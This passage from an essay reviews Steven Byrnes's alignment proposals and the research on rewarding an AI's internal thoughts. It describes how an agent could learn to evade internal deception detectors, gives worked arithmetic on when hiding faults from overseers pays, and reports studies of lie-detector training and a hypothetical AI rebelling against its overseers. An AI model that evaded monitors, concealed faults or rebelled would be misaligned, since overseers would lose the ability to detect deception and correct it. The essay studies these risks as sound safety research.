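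Some human fears last in this way. Byrnes notes that a fear of harmless garden spiders can survive thousands of encounters and may need carefully designed therapy. This fits upstream generalisation, but it also shows that the penalty can preserve a mistake.

Upstream generalisation is appealing for an AGI because it could extend a penalty for doing something to having the idea of doing it. The developers would begin by penalising deception they could see, and a learned system would recognise the thought of deceiving. The reward would then depend on thoughts as well as behaviour.

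Byrnes illustrates what he wants with a supernatural being called Omega, who offers him a worse bargain every day. By the tenth day, pressing a button would get his wife a small bubble tea but destroy a planet of billions of peaceful aliens, too far away for anyone on Earth ever to find out. He wouldn't press it, but an AGI that had got away with a series of ever worse violations would have learned that such bargains bring rewards.

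He originally explained the difference mostly by under-sculpting. In his theory, the brain's system for recognising other people learns only while people are physically present, so it never learns from experience that absent people don't count. By 2026, he thought he had overstated the connection. Pausing updates by itself produces phobias and caution. He refuses because his reward function responds to his belief about whether the aliens are happy, which is the right thing to respond to. The spider example supports this correction, since a lasting penalty can attach to anything.

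A commenter guesses that at least 1 to 5 percent of people would keep pressing the button, and thinks that police and trade do more than social instincts to keep people decent. Byrnes agrees with all of this. He needs only some people who would refuse, to show that a reward function can lead someone to refuse.

### A design borrowed from people

*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* contains Byrnes's most concrete ideas about what to build. Sympathy alone would not be safe, because an AGI that only wanted people to feel good might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. He would therefore combine sympathy with something like the human desire for approval, which in people can develop into pride in being honest or helpful. He would leave out spite if he could.

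The programmers would first have to find the AGI's concepts of human feelings and connect them to the reward function. The AGI would also have to use those concepts when it dealt with people, so the programmers would give it detectors for human faces and speech, which ordinary machine learning can supply. The AGI would then watch many videos of people and talk to live people, who would react to its work. The programmers could choose whose approval the AGI cared about, which parents can't do with their children.

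The desire for approval is dangerous because seeming honest also wins approval, and Byrnes thinks an AGI would learn to seem honest before it learned to be honest. He prefers a less direct route. Someone who loves wine tends to admire people who know about wine, and then feels proud of becoming like them. Similarly, an AGI that hated being confused might come to admire clear explanations and take pride in giving them. He imagines it advising people about the dangers of superintelligence, even when they didn't want to hear it.

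Byrnes says he hates this plan and expects it to fail, but his other ideas seem even worse to him. He also uses the route from curiosity to honesty to explain his own scruples about lying. One person's account of his own character is weak evidence for a mechanism, and he is still unsure about some of its details.

### Whether an agent could satisfy the detector too

The main objection to the programme is that a detector inside the agent is just another overseer. A commenter under the "Behaviorist" post argues that the reward would still teach the agent to "follow rules unless you can get away with it", because the agent could get away with breaking them by imitating the internal signs of sincerity.

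In the software example, hiding a fault is worth 0.78 − 2*q*, where *q* is the chance that the detector recognises the intention. This is positive when *q* is below 39 percent. Suppose the agent can think about a cover-up in two ways, and the detector recognises the first 90 percent of the time and the second 30 percent. Hiding a fault is then worth −1.02 with the first and +0.18 with the second, so training favours the second. The agent doesn't have to plan this or know that it has a detector.

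Eliezer Yudkowsky made the general point in 2022: "Optimizing against an interpreted thought optimizes against interpretability." Byrnes quotes the passage in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, where he agrees that this kind of training deserves its bad reputation but defends some versions of it.

He told the commenter that he partly agreed, since curiosity rewards don't escape his pessimistic argument. He hoped to write more about whether other rewards that depend on thoughts escape it. Soon afterwards, he admitted that he had been struggling to say exactly how such rewards avoid the problem.

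The objection applies to people too, unless their brains have a detector that rewards don't gradually corrupt. Byrnes's theory suggests one way this could work. The cortex learns its model of the world from prediction errors, while rewards train the critic. A penalty for thinking about a friend's pain can therefore make that thought unpleasant without changing how the cortex represents pain. Language models lack this separation because reinforcement learning changes the same weights that produce the activations a probe reads, so it can directly alter what the probe is meant to measure.

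A commenter on Byrnes's defence suggests another reason, that knowing what other people feel is useful for many other things. Someone who stopped representing other people's feelings accurately would be worse at bargaining, teaching and making friends. Similarly, an agent that lied would need to track what its listener believed. If the detector read the representation the agent needed for this, the agent could evade it only by becoming a worse liar. Nobody has shown that a brain-like AGI would have such a representation, or that developers could find it.

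Another comment on the same post raises, as an open question, a less direct way around the detector. Even if rewards leave the agent's concepts intact, they influence which thoughts it chooses to have. People get around their own detector this way when they avoid looking at suffering or persuade themselves that the victim deserved it. The human detector works well enough to make many people kind, but it can be evaded. An AGI might be better than people at avoiding awkward thoughts, and it could also edit its own code, which is much easier than operating on one's own brain.

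Byrnes also considers whether human honesty depends on some small chance of being caught, in which case an AGI too clever to be caught might not be honest. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures being caught and feeling ashamed. But he feels this even when the other person wouldn't mind the lie, and it hardly bothers him to annoy people by disagreeing in public when he is confident he is right. He concludes that he cares about being honest and not only about his reputation. He thinks such motives can survive a huge difference in power, but only if the reward system is set up correctly.

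### Experiments with internal rewards

Researchers can already try a limited version of the idea on language models. Goodfire, a company that studies the internals of neural networks, wants to steer models during training. Its *Intentional Design* describes the usual approach as expensive guesswork, in which developers train a model, evaluate it, adjust the set-up and start again.

In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Goodfire researchers applied this to false statements. They trained probes on the activations of Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google, to estimate whether its factual claims were true. They then used these estimates as the reward to train the model to correct or withdraw doubtful claims. With the probes flagging claims to reconsider, the resulting model was 58 percent less likely to state falsehoods than the original. It did about as well as the original on standard tests.

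The probes read a frozen copy of the original model as it processed text written by the model in training, which therefore couldn't lower their estimates by changing its own activations. This is a sensible precaution, but it makes the reward behaviourist, because any two models that wrote the same text would receive the same reward. The experiment shows that a model's activations contain useful information about accuracy, but it doesn't test whether rewarding an agent's thoughts can make it sincere.

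Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave studied deception more directly in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors Can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (2025), using a lie detector to help label the answers from which a language model learned. Training against a detector can lead a model to evade it instead of becoming honest. But the models became honest when the detector caught a large enough share of lies, or when a strong enough penalty kept the model close to its starting point. When the models learned from a fixed set of answers instead of their own attempts, the rate of deception stayed below 25 percent for detectors of realistic accuracy.

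In these results, as in the arithmetic for external overseers, the chance of detection determined what the agent learned. They don't support the claim that training against a detector always fails, or that a detector is safe to use because it examines the model's internals. Some of the remedies would also be harder to apply to a brain-like AGI. It couldn't learn only from a fixed set of answers, and Byrnes thinks that tightly limiting how much it can change would prevent it from doing anything impressive.

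A comment on Byrnes's defence describes a milder result from training a model jointly with a probe that detects false claims as the model writes them. The model reportedly became more cautious, although nothing else in the training encouraged caution.

Many safety researchers object even to studying such methods. They worry that if companies train models against the tools auditors use to detect scheming, those tools will stop working. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* answers that companies are unlikely to adopt the methods casually, because changing their highly optimised training systems would be very inconvenient. Developers could also keep some of the tools out of training and use them only for audits. This would help unless learning to evade one tool also weakened the others.

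### Discounting for uncertainty

Some of Byrnes's critics would leave the agent's thoughts alone and make the reward more cautious. The commenter who suggested subtracting five standard deviations was proposing a case of the rule

score = μ − kσ,

where μ is the estimated value of an outcome, σ is the standard deviation of that estimate, and *k* sets how cautious the rule is.

One way to measure the uncertainty is to train several reward models and see how much they disagree. Suppose three of them rate an ordinary bridge design at 5, 6 and 7, and a bizarre one at 2, 9 and 16. The means are 6 and 9, and the standard deviations are 1 and 7. An agent that maximised the mean would choose the bizarre design. If the agent instead subtracts one standard deviation from each mean (*k* = 1), the scores are 5 and 2, and it chooses the ordinary design. The rule works well here because the bizarre design's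 high average comes from a single model that has probably made a mistake.

Suppose the agent submits the ordinary design with a hidden fault that makes the bridge look cheaper. All three models learned from people who overlook such faults, so they rate it at 7, 8 and 9. The mean is 8, the standard deviation is still 1, and the score is 7. The dishonest design outscores the honest one because the reward models agree, and they agree because they all miss the fault.

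The rule has more effect if the agent applies it to its own chance of being caught. Hiding a fault earns 1 if the overseer misses it and −10 otherwise, so with a 2 percent chance of detection the mean is 0.78 and the standard deviation is 1.54. With *k* = 1, hiding the fault scores −0.76, so the agent reports it. With *k* = 5, the agent hides a fault only if the chance of detection is below about one in 3,000. At one in 10,000, hiding it still scores 0.45. Caution here works like a heavier penalty, because it lowers the chance of detection the agent will accept but doesn't give it any objection to deception. Byrnes warns that a ruthless AGI afraid of being caught will wait for a really good plan.

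A related proposal, *Risk-Averse AIs* by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley, would train AIs to value resources according to

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw),

where *w* is the AI's wealth and α sets how strongly it dislikes risk. Each extra dollar adds less than the last, so an AI with a large enough α would prefer a modest, nearly certain payment to a gamble on taking over the world. A commenter who defends the proposal argues that this would make AIs safe whatever else they valued.

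Byrnes replies with a case in which people need advice on how to stop somebody else's rogue superintelligence. Suppose rebelling would give the AI a 50 percent chance of an ideal outcome, while honest advice would work less than half the time because people might reject it. If failure is equally bad either way, rebelling is better however cautious the AI is, since success is more likely and worth more. The commenter answers that people could let the AI carry out its plans without their approval, and honest work would then nearly always succeed. Byrnes responds that an AI with that much freedom could take what it wanted without any risk. His reply doesn't refute the proposal for an AI that people can control and pay, but he expects those conditions to fail.

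Another commenter suggests that an agent could treat reward as evidence of what is valuable rather than as the thing to maximise. Such an agent would hesitate to take irreversible actions, because it might later learn that the reward was misleading. It might also treat praise for a cover-up as the overseer's mistake, which would directly address the "do not get caught" problem. But the agent would first have to care about whatever the praise was evidence of, and discounting the praise cannot make it care.
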